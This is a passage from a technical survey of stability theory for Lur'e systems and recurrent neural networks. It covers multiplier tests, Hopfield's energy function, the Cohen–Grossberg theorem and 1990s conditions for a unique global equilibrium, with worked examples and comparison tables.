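Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, found a different reason to doubt that the test is exact. They considered d identical copies of the linear part, connected through a single nonlinearity that acts on all d signals together and is the gradient of a convex function. A multiplier that works for one copy also works for any number of copies, so the test proves much more than stability of the original loop. They showed that the test is exact for this stronger property. If no multiplier exists, some number of copies and some nonlinearity give a loop with an arbitrarily large response to disturbances. They conjectured that the test is not exact for a single copy, because a similar upper bound in robust control is exact only after such copying.

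### A stable loop with no multiplier

Their numerical example later settled the matter. It has positive feedback, y = Gφ(y), with

G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9).

For a constant gain h, the characteristic polynomial is z² + (1.8 − 1.1h)z + 0.9 − 0.6h. As h rises from zero, a root first reaches the unit circle at z = 1, when 1.7h = 3.7. The loop is therefore stable for constant gains up to 3.7/1.7 ≈ 2.176.

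Instability begins slightly earlier. Let φ(y) = (73/34)·max(0, y − 722), which is a ReLU with a threshold and has slopes 0 and 73/34 ≈ 2.1471. The loop obeys

yₙ₊₂ = −1.8yₙ₊₁ − 0.9yₙ + 1.1φ(yₙ₊₁) + 0.6φ(yₙ).

If the first two values are 1980 and 722, for which φ is 2701 and 0, the next value is −1299.6 − 1782 + 1620.6 = −1461. The two after that are 1980 and 722, so the cycle repeats forever. Kharitenko gives the same limit, 2.1471, using a general method for constructing such cycles. Between 2.1471 and 2.176, the loop is a counterexample to Kalman's conjecture.

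Multipliers stop working much earlier, at a slope of about 1.8408. One can check by hand that none exists for k = 2. With positive feedback, the test requires

R(ω) = Re[M(z)(G(z) − 1/2)] < 0, where z = e^{jω},

at every frequency. Consider the sum 5R(72°) + R(144°). For M = 1 it is about 1.58. For M = 1 − z⁻ⁱ with i = 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is about 4.98, 0.33, 2.17 and 0.42, after which the values repeat with a zero at every multiple of 5. Every allowed M is a combination of 1 and the terms 1 − z⁻ⁱ with nonnegative weights, so the sum is never negative. R therefore cannot be negative at both frequencies. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* developed this type of argument.

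To prove the loop stable anyway, Kharitenko used inequalities that multipliers cannot produce. An O'Shea–Zames–Falb inequality contains only products of an input and an output, apart from the loop transformation that introduces k. Kharitenko also allowed products of two inputs or two outputs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied the first example, which involves just two time steps. If φ is monotone with φ(0) = 0, and φ₁ and φ₂ are its outputs for the inputs y₁ and y₂, then

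y₁² + y₂² + φ₁² + φ₂² + 2φ₁(3y₁/4 + y₂) + 2φ₂(3y₂/4 − 2y₁) ≥ 0.

To prove this for y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ 0, we can write y₁ = a + b, y₂ = a, φ₁ = c + d and φ₂ = c, with a, b, c and d nonnegative. The last two terms sum to at least −2.5bc. The squares sum to at least b² + 2c², which is at least 2√2·bc, or about 2.83bc. The other orderings work in the same way.

This inequality is not an O'Shea–Zames–Falb inequality plus a sum of squares. For two steps, a multiplier is a 2 × 2 matrix M with no positive off-diagonal entries and no negative row or column sums. The cross terms in the inequality have the matrix B with rows (3/4, 1) and (−2, 3/4). For the remainder to be a sum of squares, every row and column of B − M must have length at most 1. The upper right entry of B − M is at least 1, so the entry below it must be zero, which makes the lower right entry of M equal to 3/4. The second row of M cannot have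 a negative sum, so the lower left entry of M is at least −3/4. The lower left entry of B − M is therefore at most −5/4, which makes its row and column longer than 1.

For the full loop, Kharitenko applied such inequalities at each time step to a window of the last N inputs and outputs. A solver looks for a quadratic function V of the plant's state and the recent signals, and a quadratic form q that is nonnegative on every window a monotone φ can produce. If q plus the change in V is always negative, V decreases and the loop is stable. The table gives the largest slope limits this method certified, first with q restricted to O'Shea–Zames–Falb inequalities and then with the larger class.

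| Window length N | O'Shea–Zames–Falb inequalities only | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2845 | 0.3317 |
| 3 | 0.8035 | 1.2304 |
| 4 | 1.7046 | 2.0784 |
| 5 | 1.7336 | 2.1466 |
| 6 | 1.8315 | 2.1466 |

The circle criterion proves this loop stable only for slopes up to about 0.22. The new test reaches within about 0.0005 of 2.1471, a slope at which the loop has a cycle, while the best multipliers stop more than 0.3 below it. To rule out rounding errors in the solver, Kharitenko also published matrices with rational entries that satisfy the conditions exactly for N = 4 and k = 2. These matrices disprove the conjecture because no multiplier exists at that slope.

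### What the stronger test costs

The difficulty is guaranteeing that q is nonnegative on every window. A monotone φ keeps the outputs in the same order as the inputs, with zero included in the ordering. For N time steps there are (N + 1)! orderings. Within each ordering, nonnegative gaps between neighboring values describe all the inputs and outputs. When q is written in terms of these gaps, its matrix Q must therefore be *copositive*, meaning that wᵀQw ≥ 0 for every vector w without negative entries. For example, the form 2w₁w₂ has this property, although it is negative when w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs.

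Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. A single vector with wᵀQw < 0 proves that a matrix Q is not copositive, but no known algorithm can always confirm copositivity in polynomial time. Kharitenko therefore used a stricter condition that a semidefinite solver can handle, requiring Q to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. Each ordering still needs its own matrix. For a loop with a single nonlinearity, a window of four steps requires 120 matrices of size 8 × 8, one of six steps requires 5,040 of size 12 × 12, and one of ten steps requires 39,916,800 matrices.

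## Hopfield's energy function and networks with several resting states

The classical tests are all used to prove that a single equilibrium is stable, but Hopfield wanted networks with many stable equilibria. Each stored memory is one of these equilibria, and a network that starts from part of a memory should settle into the whole memory. To prove that such networks settle, he used a function that decreases along every trajectory, as Lur'e and Postnikov had done, but his function can have several minima.

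### The energy and its derivative

The model that Hopfield published in 1984 also describes an electrical circuit. The state xᵢ is the voltage at the input of amplifier i, and vᵢ = φᵢ(xᵢ) is the voltage at its output. A resistor between two amplifiers sets the size of each weight, and an extra inverting amplifier supplies the negative ones. For the network ẋ = −Dx + Wφ(x) + u, with increasing functions φᵢ that are zero at zero, the energy is

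E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ dᵢ∫₀^{vᵢ} φᵢ⁻¹(s)ds.

The derivative of E with respect to the output vᵢ is

∂E/∂vᵢ = −½ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)vⱼ − uᵢ + dᵢxᵢ.

If the weights are symmetric, wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, the sum becomes Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ and the whole expression equals −ẋᵢ. This is the only step that uses symmetry. By the chain rule,

Ė = −Σᵢ ẋᵢv̇ᵢ = −Σᵢ φᵢ′(xᵢ)ẋᵢ².

Since the activations are increasing functions, no term in the last sum is negative. If their slopes are strictly positive, the energy falls as long as any neuron is changing.

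Convergence also requires trajectories to stay bounded. They do if φ is bounded, because the decay term −Dx then outweighs the other terms once x is large. By *LaSalle's invariance principle*, a bounded trajectory approaches the set of states in which a trajectory can remain with Ė = 0, which here is the set of equilibria. If the equilibria are isolated, each trajectory converges to one of them. The argument can fail if φ is unbounded. For example, the single neuron ẋ = −x + 2max(0, x) + 1 has no equilibrium, and its energy is E = −v²/2 − v for v ≥ 0. This energy keeps decreasing as the state goes to infinity.

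The state moves downhill in energy, but not by the steepest route, because the outputs follow v̇ᵢ = −φᵢ′(xᵢ)·∂E/∂vᵢ. A nearly saturated neuron has a small φᵢ′(xᵢ), so its output changes slowly however steep the energy is. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues call this a preconditioned gradient flow in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026).

### The Cohen–Grossberg theorem

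A year before Hopfield's paper, Cohen and Grossberg (1983) had published a more general result in *Absolute Stability of Global Pattern Formation and Parallel Memory Storage by Competitive Neural Networks*. Their system is

ẋᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖφₖ(xₖ)],

where the factors aᵢ are positive, the functions φₖ never decrease and cᵢₖ = cₖᵢ. The function

V = −Σᵢ ∫₀^{xᵢ} bᵢ(s)φᵢ′(s)ds + ½ Σⱼₖ cⱼₖφⱼ(xⱼ)φₖ(xₖ)

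then has the derivative

V̇ = −Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ)φᵢ′(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖφₖ(xₖ)]² ≤ 0.

Setting aᵢ = 1, bᵢ(xᵢ) = uᵢ − dᵢxᵢ and cᵢₖ = −wᵢₖ gives Hopfield's network, and V becomes his energy. The factor aᵢ lets a neuron's sensitivity depend on its own activity. It also brings in models from other fields, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species. For example, let

ẋ₁ = x₁(1 − x₁ − 2x₂), ẋ₂ = x₂(1 − 2x₁ − x₂).

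Here V = −x₁ − x₂ + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + 2x₁x₂. It has minima of −1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one species has died out. The equilibrium at (1/3, 1/3), where both survive, is a saddle with V = −1/3. The species that starts with the larger population survives, and the other dies out.

Much of the 1983 proof deals with neurons that send no signal below a threshold. Below the threshold, φᵢ′ = 0, so V can stay constant while xᵢ is still changing. Cohen and Grossberg first showed that the neurons above their thresholds settle if their possible equilibrium values form a countable set. The input to each neuron below its threshold then tends to a constant, and the neuron follows a one-dimensional equation with a disturbance that tends to zero. This neuron also settles if bᵢ is not constant on any interval. For smooth aᵢ, bᵢ and φᵢ, the countability condition holds for almost every choice of the weights.

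The published theorem assumes that no cᵢₖ is negative, which means that the neurons only inhibit one another. A positive weight in Hopfield's network corresponds to a negative cᵢₖ, so the theorem as published does not cover networks with positive weights. But the formula for V̇ holds for either sign. The assumption keeps trajectories bounded, and a bounded φ does this without it. Hirsch (1989) states the result for weights of both signs in his review *Convergent Activation Dynamics in Continuous Time Networks*.

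### Two neurons with two memories

Take two neurons that excite each other with strength 1.5:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 1.5tanh(x₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 1.5tanh(x₁).

At an equilibrium, x₁ = x₂. If x₁ were larger, tanh(x₁) would exceed tanh(x₂), and by the two equations x₂ would be larger than x₁, which is a contradiction. So x₁ = 1.5tanh(x₁), which has the solutions 0 and ±1.288.

| Equilibrium | Eigenvalues of the linearization | Energy |
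|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 and −2.5 | 0 |
| (1.288, 1.288) | −0.61 and −1.39 | −0.23 |
| (−1.288, −1.288) | −0.61 and −1.39 | −0.23 |

The origin is unstable and the other two equilibria are stable. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0 separates the states that lead to one stable equilibrium from those that lead to the other. A network that starts at (3, −1) therefore settles at (1.288, 1.288), retrieving the memory "both positive" from a state in which the second neuron had the wrong sign.

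The usual way to store larger patterns is the *Hebbian rule*. For each pattern, it raises wᵢⱼ if neurons i and j have the same sign in the pattern and lowers it if they have opposite signs, so W is symmetric. With an odd activation such as tanh and no input, the network also stores the negative of every pattern. Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024) report in *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* that the original estimate of capacity was about 0.14N patterns for N neurons. A later, stricter estimate, for exact retrieval, is N/(6 log N). For 1,000 neurons, these formulas give 140 and 24 patterns.

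The minima also depend on the steepness of the activation. With tanh(gx) in place of tanh(x), the integral term in the energy is proportional to 1/g. As g grows, this term vanishes and the minima move to the corners, where every output is ±1. Hopfield showed that they then coincide with the stable states of his 1982 model, whose neurons are either on or off. As g falls, the minima move inward and disappear one after another. In the two-neuron example, both memories disappear once g falls below 2/3, and the origin then attracts every trajectory.

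### How the energy differs from a Lur'e–Postnikov function

Both functions combine a quadratic form with integrals of the nonlinearities. The integral in Hopfield's energy is that of φ⁻¹, but the areas under φ and φ⁻¹ together fill a rectangle with sides xᵢ and φᵢ(xᵢ). The last term of E is therefore

Σᵢ dᵢ[xᵢφᵢ(xᵢ) − ∫₀^{xᵢ} φᵢ(s)ds],

and the integral of φ appears with a minus sign.

| | Lur'e–Postnikov function | Hopfield's energy |
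|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form | xᵀPx, where P is free | −½φ(x)ᵀWφ(x), where the network fixes W |
| Integral of φᵢ | Added, with a free weight λᵢ | Subtracted, with the weight dᵢ |
| Minima | One, at the equilibrium | One or more |

The energy of the two-neuron network, unlike a Lur'e–Postnikov function, is negative at both memories and stays bounded. It approaches −0.11 as x₁ and x₂ both go to infinity.

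The energy argument covers weights of any size and activations of any steepness, provided that W is symmetric. Lur'e–Postnikov functions don't need symmetry, and one of them was used to prove that the pair of lags ẋ₁ = −x₁ − aφ(x₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + aφ(x₁) is stable. For the same pair, with a = 10 and φ = tanh, the energy given by Hopfield's formula increases at a rate of about 2.3 at the state (1, −2).

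### Two claims under one name

The energy argument proves that every trajectory settles at some resting state, whereas absolute stability in the sense of control theory means that every trajectory settles at the same one. Hirsch calls a network *convergent* in the first case and *globally asymptotically stable* in the second.

Cohen and Grossberg's title uses "absolute stability" for the first claim. By *global pattern formation* they mean that the state tends to a limit for every input and every initial state. "Absolute" means that this holds for every choice of parameters in a class. They wanted this guarantee because learning slowly and unpredictably changes a network's weights, and the network should not begin to oscillate as a result. Like the control theorists, they wanted a property that survives any change within known bounds, but theirs allows infinitely many equilibria.

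Later papers use the same words for the second claim, sometimes about the same equations. Lu and Chen (2003), in *New Conditions on Global Stability of Cohen-Grossberg Neural Networks*, give conditions for these networks to be "absolutely stable" with a single equilibrium, and estimate how fast they converge. Goundar and Vanualailai, in *Convergence Criteria for a Hopfield-type Neural Network*, first describe neural networks as systems with several equilibrium states, then prove that under certain conditions one equilibrium attracts every trajectory.

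An associative memory needs several equilibria, but they are a defect in a circuit that solves an optimization problem. Hopfield and Tank proposed such circuits in *Computing with Neural Circuits*. The designer chooses the weights so that the energy equals the quantity to be minimized, and reads the answer from the resting state. If the energy has several minima, the circuit may stop at a poor one. Finding the lowest is NP-hard in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Binary and Analog Symmetric Hopfield Nets* proves for a discrete-time version of the network, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. A designer who wants the same answer from every starting point has to restrict the weights, and in the 1990s researchers determined which symmetric weights guarantee a single equilibrium for every input.

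### Asymmetric weights

If W is not symmetric, the derivative of the energy gains a term:

Ė = −Σᵢ φᵢ′(xᵢ)ẋᵢ² + ½v̇ᵀ(W − Wᵀ)v.

The new term can have either sign. Biological networks generally have this term because a cortical neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. As Montanari and colleagues point out, W is then asymmetric whenever neurons of both kinds interact. Some asymmetric networks still settle, like the pair of lags, but others, such as certain one-way rings of three neurons, oscillate forever.

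Hopfield expected approximate symmetry to be enough in practice and cited experiments with his earlier model. Cohen and Grossberg warned that it may not be. Their example is a system of three competing species, due to May and Leonard:

ẋ₁ = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃),

with the other two equations following by rotating the indices. If β > 1 > α and α + β > 2, every trajectory that starts with positive, unequal populations oscillates forever. The values α = 0.99 and β = 1.02 satisfy these conditions, although the matrix of interactions is then nearly symmetric.

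The two views are compatible. The only symmetric matrix that this example can approach has α = β = 1, and for that matrix every state with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 is an equilibrium. A state displaced along this plane does not return, so a slight asymmetry can make it drift. Hirsch proved that if the equilibria are isolated and a function decreases along every other trajectory, then every trajectory still ends up close to an equilibrium when the errors are small enough. A network with well-separated memories therefore tolerates some asymmetry, but the theorem gives no simple bound on how much.

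Hirsch also found asymmetric networks that settle because of their structure. In one class, the neurons form groups with symmetric weights inside each group, and influence between groups runs in one direction only. If the activations are strictly increasing and no eigenvalue at any equilibrium has a zero real part, such a network still has a function that decreases until the network rests. In another class, all connections between neurons are excitatory and every neuron can influence every other, directly or indirectly. Almost every trajectory approaches the set of equilibria, though no one knows an energy function for these networks.

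Richardson applies the methods of absolute stability to networks with several equilibria, without requiring symmetry. He gives matrix conditions under which a network is *2-contracting* for every slope-restricted φ, which means that small two-dimensional areas shrink exponentially as they move with the flow. This rules out periodic orbits, since the flow would carry the smallest surface bounded by such an orbit to an even smaller surface with the same boundary, which is impossible. Unlike the classical tests, these conditions allow more than one resting state.

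Other researchers use asymmetry on purpose, since a network with symmetric weights cannot store a sequence. *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) cites a construction in which n on–off neurons run through all 2ⁿ states in a single cycle, but the weights must be designed case by case. In *Storing Infinite Dynamical Attractors in Nonreciprocal Associative Neural Networks*, Aguilera and De Martino (2026) analyzed large networks that store many cycles or chaotic patterns at once. They found that when the eigenvalues of the stored patterns' coupling matrices align, the capacity for cycles falls far below the classical limit for fixed memories.

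Symmetric weights also do not guarantee stability if the feedback is slow. Hopfield required amplifiers that respond much faster than the rest of the circuit, and Cohen and Grossberg noted that slowing the inhibitory signals can cause lasting oscillations even with symmetric weights. A similar effect occurs in networks of on–off neurons, and *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) shows that the energy argument holds when the neurons update one at a time but not when they all update together. For example, two neurons that each copy the other's last state can alternate forever between (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

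### How long settling takes

The energy decreases at the rate Σφᵢ′ẋᵢ², which can be arbitrarily small far from any minimum, so the argument gives no bound on the convergence time. In the two-neuron example, the distance between a state near the origin and the dividing line x₁ + x₂ = 0 grows in proportion to e^(t/2). A state that starts a millionth of a unit from the line takes about 28 time units to move clearly toward one memory, compared with a decay time of 1 for a single neuron.

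*Exponential transients in continuous-time symmetric Hopfield nets* (2001) proves that the worst-case settling time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This matters most for optimization circuits, whose appeal was that they would settle quickly.

### Which memory the network reaches

A network can converge to the wrong minimum, either a *spurious* one that no one meant to store or a memory other than the one the cue came from. In two dimensions one can draw the boundary between the basins of attraction, but in large networks it is hard to compute. For networks of on–off neurons, Floréen and Orponen (1993), in *Attraction Radii in Binary Hopfield Nets Are Hard to Compute*, proved that it is NP-hard to determine how many wrong signs the network can correct when recalling a stored memory, and that even approximating this number is hard. They also proved, in *On the Computational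 Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets*, that counting the stable states is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem.

Supplying the cue as a constant input instead of an initial state changes the energy. If both neurons in the example receive the input c, the memory "both negative" disappears once c exceeds about 0.208. With c = 0.5, the only equilibrium is (1.94, 1.94). When the input then returns to zero, the network settles at (1.288, 1.288), whereas after an input of −0.5 it settles at the other memory. The output at zero input therefore depends on what came before. Hirsch compares networks run this way to unreliable finite-state machines, since the inputs alone do not determine where they settle.

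Betteti and colleagues add that a constant input containing a mixture of memories can distort the energy until none of its minima is a stored pattern. A changing input adds −Σᵢ u̇ᵢvᵢ to Ė, so the energy may rise. They propose letting the input set the weights instead. For a stored pattern ξ of +1s and −1s, the overlap α = ξᵀu measures how closely the input matches the pattern, and α multiplies that pattern's contribution to W. A memory γξ then exists only if α > 1, and its size γ solves γ = αφ(γ). With α = 1.5 and φ again tanh, γ is 1.288. If several memories exist, each is stable only if its overlap exceeds a second, higher threshold. If no overlap exceeds 1, the network settles at the origin and retrieves nothing.

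In simulations averaged over 50 retrieval tasks, the classic network with mixed inputs settled in a blend of memories, while the new one retrieved the memory that dominated the input. When only one memory's overlap exceeds 1, almost every initial state leads to that memory or its negative. The energy argument again applies, provided the input changes much more slowly than the neurons.

In *Memory flows*, Betteti, Martin and colleagues (2026) have the network itself produce the slow change, through a slow feedback variable that makes the current memory less stable and steers the fast neurons to the next one on a prescribed graph of transitions. They derive how long the network stays at each memory and how strong the feedback must be for the sequence to continue.

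## Conditions for a single global equilibrium in the 1990s

Unlike an associative memory, an optimization circuit of the kind Hopfield and Tank proposed should have only one resting state. If it has several, it can settle in one that is not the best solution, called a *spurious response*. Zhang, Wang and Liu recount in *A Comprehensive Review of Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) that complicated sets of equilibria hampered the early applications.

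The guarantee of a single equilibrium has to hold for every constant input, because the input encodes the problem's data and one circuit should solve many problems. It also has to hold for many activations, because engineers know an amplifier's curve only roughly and want it to be steep. Steeper activations shrink the term by which the energy differs from the quantity to be minimized. In *On absolute stability of neural networks*, Forti, Liberatore and colleagues (1994) therefore call a network absolutely stable if, for every activation in a class and every constant input, it has one equilibrium that attracts every trajectory.

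### Symmetric weights

Forti, Manetti and Marini (1994), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for absolute stability of neural networks*, solved the problem for symmetric W. They considered activations that are smooth, bounded and strictly increasing, with no limit on the slope. For this class, the network ẋ = −Dx + Wφ(x) + u is absolutely stable exactly when W is *negative semidefinite*, meaning it has no positive eigenvalue.

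Their proof was rather complex. Liang and Wu (1998), in *A simple proof of a necessary and sufficient condition for absolute stability*, needed only Hopfield's convergence result and basic facts about symmetric matrices. An argument from these ingredients starts with two equilibria x and x′. Let z = x − x′ and ψ = φ(x) − φ(x′). Subtracting the two equilibrium equations gives Dz = Wψ, and multiplying by ψᵀ gives

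Σᵢ dᵢzᵢψᵢ = ψᵀWψ.

If W is negative semidefinite, the right-hand side is at most zero. On the left, zᵢ and ψᵢ have the same sign because φᵢ is increasing, so the sum is positive unless z = 0. There is therefore at most one equilibrium, and at least one exists because the activations are bounded. By Hopfield's energy argument, every trajectory converges to this equilibrium. The equilibrium is also stable because the energy is a strictly convex function of the outputs and has its minimum there.

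For the other direction, suppose that W has an eigenvalue λ > 0 with a unit eigenvector ξ. Take u = 0 and φᵢ(x) = tanh(hx) for every neuron. Near the origin the energy is approximately

E ≈ −½vᵀ(W − D/h)v,

where v is the vector of outputs. For v = εξ this equals −½ε²(λ − ξᵀDξ/h), which is negative once h exceeds ξᵀDξ/λ. A trajectory that starts there cannot end at the origin, where the energy is zero, since its energy never rises. It must settle at some other equilibrium, and because tanh is odd, the mirror image of that state is an equilibrium too. A single positive eigenvalue and steep enough activations thus produce at least three equilibria.

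Under the theorem, no symmetric network without self-connections is absolutely stable unless all its weights are zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so a nonzero symmetric matrix with a zero diagonal must have a positive eigenvalue. For example, two neurons that inhibit each other with weight −1 have a weight matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1. With steep activations, the neurons form a switch in which either can be on while the other is off. If each neuron also inhibits itself with weight −1, the eigenvalues become 0 and −2 and the network is absolutely stable.

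Forti, Manetti and Marini conclude that circuits with negative semidefinite W form the largest class that can solve optimization problems without the risk of spurious responses. The quadratic part of the energy, −½vᵀWv, is convex exactly when W is negative semidefinite, so these circuits can minimize only convex quadratic functions. This excludes the hard combinatorial problems that had attracted attention to Hopfield's networks.

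### Asymmetric weights and diagonal stability

A circuit designed with symmetric weights will have slightly asymmetric ones once someone builds it. Circuits that handle constraints are asymmetric by design. Suppose that a circuit is to minimize ½vᵀSv − sᵀv subject to the constraints Rv ≤ r. One group of neurons represents the variables v, and each neuron in a second group responds when the variables violate one of the constraints. An active constraint neuron pushes the variables back, so the weights in the two directions have opposite signs:

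```
W  =   −S    −Rᵀ
        R     0
```

The output of a constraint neuron is zero while its constraint holds and rises steeply once the constraint is violated, like the current through a diode. This activation has a flat part and is unbounded, and the 1994 theorem doesn't cover activations with either property.

Forti and Tesi (1995), in *New conditions for global stability of neural networks*, covered both asymmetric weights and activations of this type. Suppose that the slopes of φᵢ lie in [0, Gᵢ], and let G be the diagonal matrix of these limits. If the matrix −W + DG⁻¹ is *diagonally stable*, then for every constant input the network has exactly one equilibrium, and it is globally asymptotically stable. Diagonal stability means that

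Λ(DG⁻¹ − W) + (DG⁻¹ − W)ᵀΛ is positive definite

for some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries λᵢ. If the slopes have no upper limit, the term DG⁻¹ disappears. The condition is then that ΛW + WᵀΛ be negative semidefinite for some Λ, and −W is called *diagonally semistable*.

For the circuit with constraints, Λ = I is enough. The blocks −Rᵀ and R cancel in W + Wᵀ, leaving only −2S, and S has no negative eigenvalue if the problem is convex. Forti and Tesi concluded that circuits for linear and quadratic programming settle to one equilibrium even when the constraint amplifiers take time to respond, as they do in any real circuit. An earlier stability result had assumed that they respond instantly.

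The uniqueness argument for symmetric weights also works here, with ψᵀΛ as the multiplier. Two equilibria again satisfy Dz = Wψ, and the slope limits give zᵢψᵢ ≥ ψᵢ²/Gᵢ. Multiplying the equation on the left by ψᵀΛ and applying this bound gives ψᵀΛ(DG⁻¹ − W)ψ ≤ 0. Diagonal stability then implies ψ = 0, so Dz = 0 and therefore z = 0.

Existence must be proved separately because φ may be unbounded. Let H(x) = −Dx + Wφ(x), and assume for simplicity that φ(0) = 0. The same multiplication shows that the size of φ(x), and therefore that of x, is at most a fixed multiple of the size of H(x). So H(x) goes to infinity whenever x does. A continuous one-to-one map from n-dimensional space to itself with this property reaches every point, so some x satisfies H(x) = −u, and that x is an equilibrium. The neuron ẋ = −x + 2max(0, x) + 1, which has no equilibrium, fails the test because −2 + 1 is negative.

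To prove stability, measure the state from the equilibrium, so that ż = −Dz + Wψ(z), and take the Lur'e–Postnikov function

V = ½zᵀD⁻¹z + k Σᵢ λᵢ∫₀^{zᵢ} ψᵢ(s)ds, with k > 0.

Its derivative is

V̇ = −zᵀz + zᵀD⁻¹Wψ − kψᵀΛDz + kψᵀΛWψ.

The slope limits ensure that the last two terms sum to at most −kψᵀΛ(DG⁻¹ − W)ψ, and diagonal stability makes this at most −kε|ψ|² for some ε > 0. Completing the square shows that the first two terms sum to at most ¼|D⁻¹Wψ|², which is at most (β/4)|ψ|², where β is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀD⁻²W. If k is larger than β/(4ε), V̇ is negative whenever ψ is not zero. If ψ is zero, V̇ = −|z|². So V decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium.

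This proof constructs a solution of the Popov LMI, with P = ½D⁻¹, so the Popov LMI also certifies every network that passes Forti and Tesi's test. The advantage of their test is that it has fewer unknowns. For 20 neurons, a solver has to find the 20 entries of Λ, compared with 250 numbers for the Popov LMI.

For symmetric W the test is exact. If W − DG⁻¹ is negative definite, Λ = I satisfies the condition. If it is not, the linear activations φᵢ(x) = Gᵢx give a linear network with matrix −D + WG. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as G^½(W − DG⁻¹)G^½, and at least one of them is not negative. It is therefore enough to test linear activations for symmetric networks, as Aizerman and Kalman had supposed for loops with one nonlinearity.

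The slope limits also make the guarantee robust to small errors in the weights. The matrix of the two mutually inhibiting neurons with self-inhibition has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so a tiny error can make that eigenvalue positive and rule out absolute stability for unlimited slopes. With finite slopes, the positive term DG⁻¹ leaves a margin.

### The proof without a slope limit

For activations with unlimited slopes, Forti and Tesi's stability proof required strictly increasing functions, which excludes constraint neurons because their activation functions have a flat part. They also assumed throughout that φ(0) = 0, which excludes the logistic function. In 1997 Xue-Bin Liang and Li-De Wu removed both assumptions.

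The condition φ(0) = 0 is easy to remove. Replacing φ(x) with φ(x) − φ(0) changes the network only by the constant vector Wφ(0), which can be added to the input, and the theorem holds for every constant input.

To allow flat activations, Liang and Wu used the same function V but let k depend on the initial state. Diagonal semistability only shows that the term kψᵀΛWψ is not positive, so the proof has to rely on −kψᵀΛDz. In a bounded region, a function ψᵢ that is *locally Lipschitz* (its slopes are bounded on every bounded interval) satisfies |ψᵢ(zᵢ)| ≤ ρ|zᵢ| for some number ρ. This gives

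ψᵀΛDz ≥ (m/ρ)|ψ|²,

where m is the smallest of the products λᵢdᵢ. Any k larger than βρ/(4m) then makes V decrease in the region.

As published, this choice of k is circular. The number ρ depends on how far the state can travel, and Liang and Wu bound that distance by a level of V, which contains k. For activations that grow as fast as y³, there may be no k that satisfies both requirements. The gap is easy to close, because the sum U = Σλᵢ∫ψᵢ also decreases by itself:

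U̇ = −ψᵀΛDz + ψᵀΛWψ ≤ 0.

U therefore never exceeds its initial value. If ψᵢ is not identically zero on one side of the origin, its integral grows without limit there, so the bound on U limits zᵢ. Where ψᵢ is zero, the inequality |ψᵢ| ≤ ρ|zᵢ| holds anyway. One can therefore choose a ρ that depends only on the starting point, and then choose k. The result therefore covers every nondecreasing, locally Lipschitz activation, bounded or not.

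### A ring of three neurons and a pair

Two small networks show how much the choice of test matters. Both have D = I and slopes in [0, 1], so Forti and Tesi's condition requires I − W to be diagonally stable.

In the first network, three neurons form a ring in which each one inhibits the next:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − gφ(x₃), ẋ₂ = −x₂ − gφ(x₁), ẋ₃ = −x₃ − gφ(x₂).

The eigenvalues of W are −g and g/2 ± j(√3/2)g. With φ = tanh and no input, the linearization at the origin is W − I, so the origin loses stability at g = 2, when two eigenvalues reach ±j√3. With Λ = I in the test, the symmetric part of I − W has eigenvalues 1 + g and 1 − g/2 (twice), which are all positive exactly when g < 2. The criterion therefore certifies the ring over the whole range of g in which the origin is stable in the tanh case, and it does so for every activation with slopes in [0, 1] and every constant input.

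When g > 2, the ring with φ = tanh still has only one equilibrium. At equilibrium, each unit's state is a decreasing function of the previous unit's state. Composing these three functions around the ring gives another decreasing function, which can have only one fixed point. Since the origin is unstable and trajectories stay bounded, almost all of them keep moving forever.

The other network is the pair of lags with opposite signs that the Popov LMI certified for every a. Its weight matrix is

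```
W  =    0    −a
        a     0
```

Here W + Wᵀ = 0, so the symmetric part of I − W is I and the criterion holds for every a. This network is also the smallest version of the circuit with constraints, where neuron 1 represents the variable and neuron 2 represents the constraint.

Older tests certify much less. Zhang and colleagues list one, the *norm bound*, which requires the largest singular value of W to be smaller than the smallest decay rate. For slopes up to 1, it certifies the ring when g < 1 and the pair when a < 1. It uses only the size of the slopes, so it also covers slopes between −1 and 0, and both limits are exact for that larger class. If every φᵢ(x) = −x, the ring's linearization has the eigenvalue g − 1, which reaches zero at g = 1. If φ₁(x) = x and φ₂(x) = −x, the pair's linearization has the eigenvalue a − 1, which reaches zero at a = 1.

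The circle LMI falls between these tests. Both weight matrices are *normal*, meaning that WWᵀ = WᵀW, and for a normal W one can take all the sector weights equal to 1 and choose a P that multiplies each eigenvector of W by a number p. For an eigenvalue μ = α + jβ, the LMI then becomes |pμ + 1|² < 4p. Some p satisfies this exactly when

β² < 4(1 − α).

The circle LMI requires the eigenvalues of W to lie to the left of a parabola. Forti and Tesi's condition for a normal W is only α < 1, which allows the eigenvalues to lie anywhere to the left of a vertical line. The two conditions agree when the eigenvalues are real, but the circle LMI is more conservative the faster the network tends to oscillate. Its limit is a = 2 for the pair, where μ = ±ja, and g = 4/3 for the ring. No other choice of P and weights improves on these limits.

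| Test | Ring of three, gain g | Pair with weights −a and a |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | g < 1 | a < 1 |
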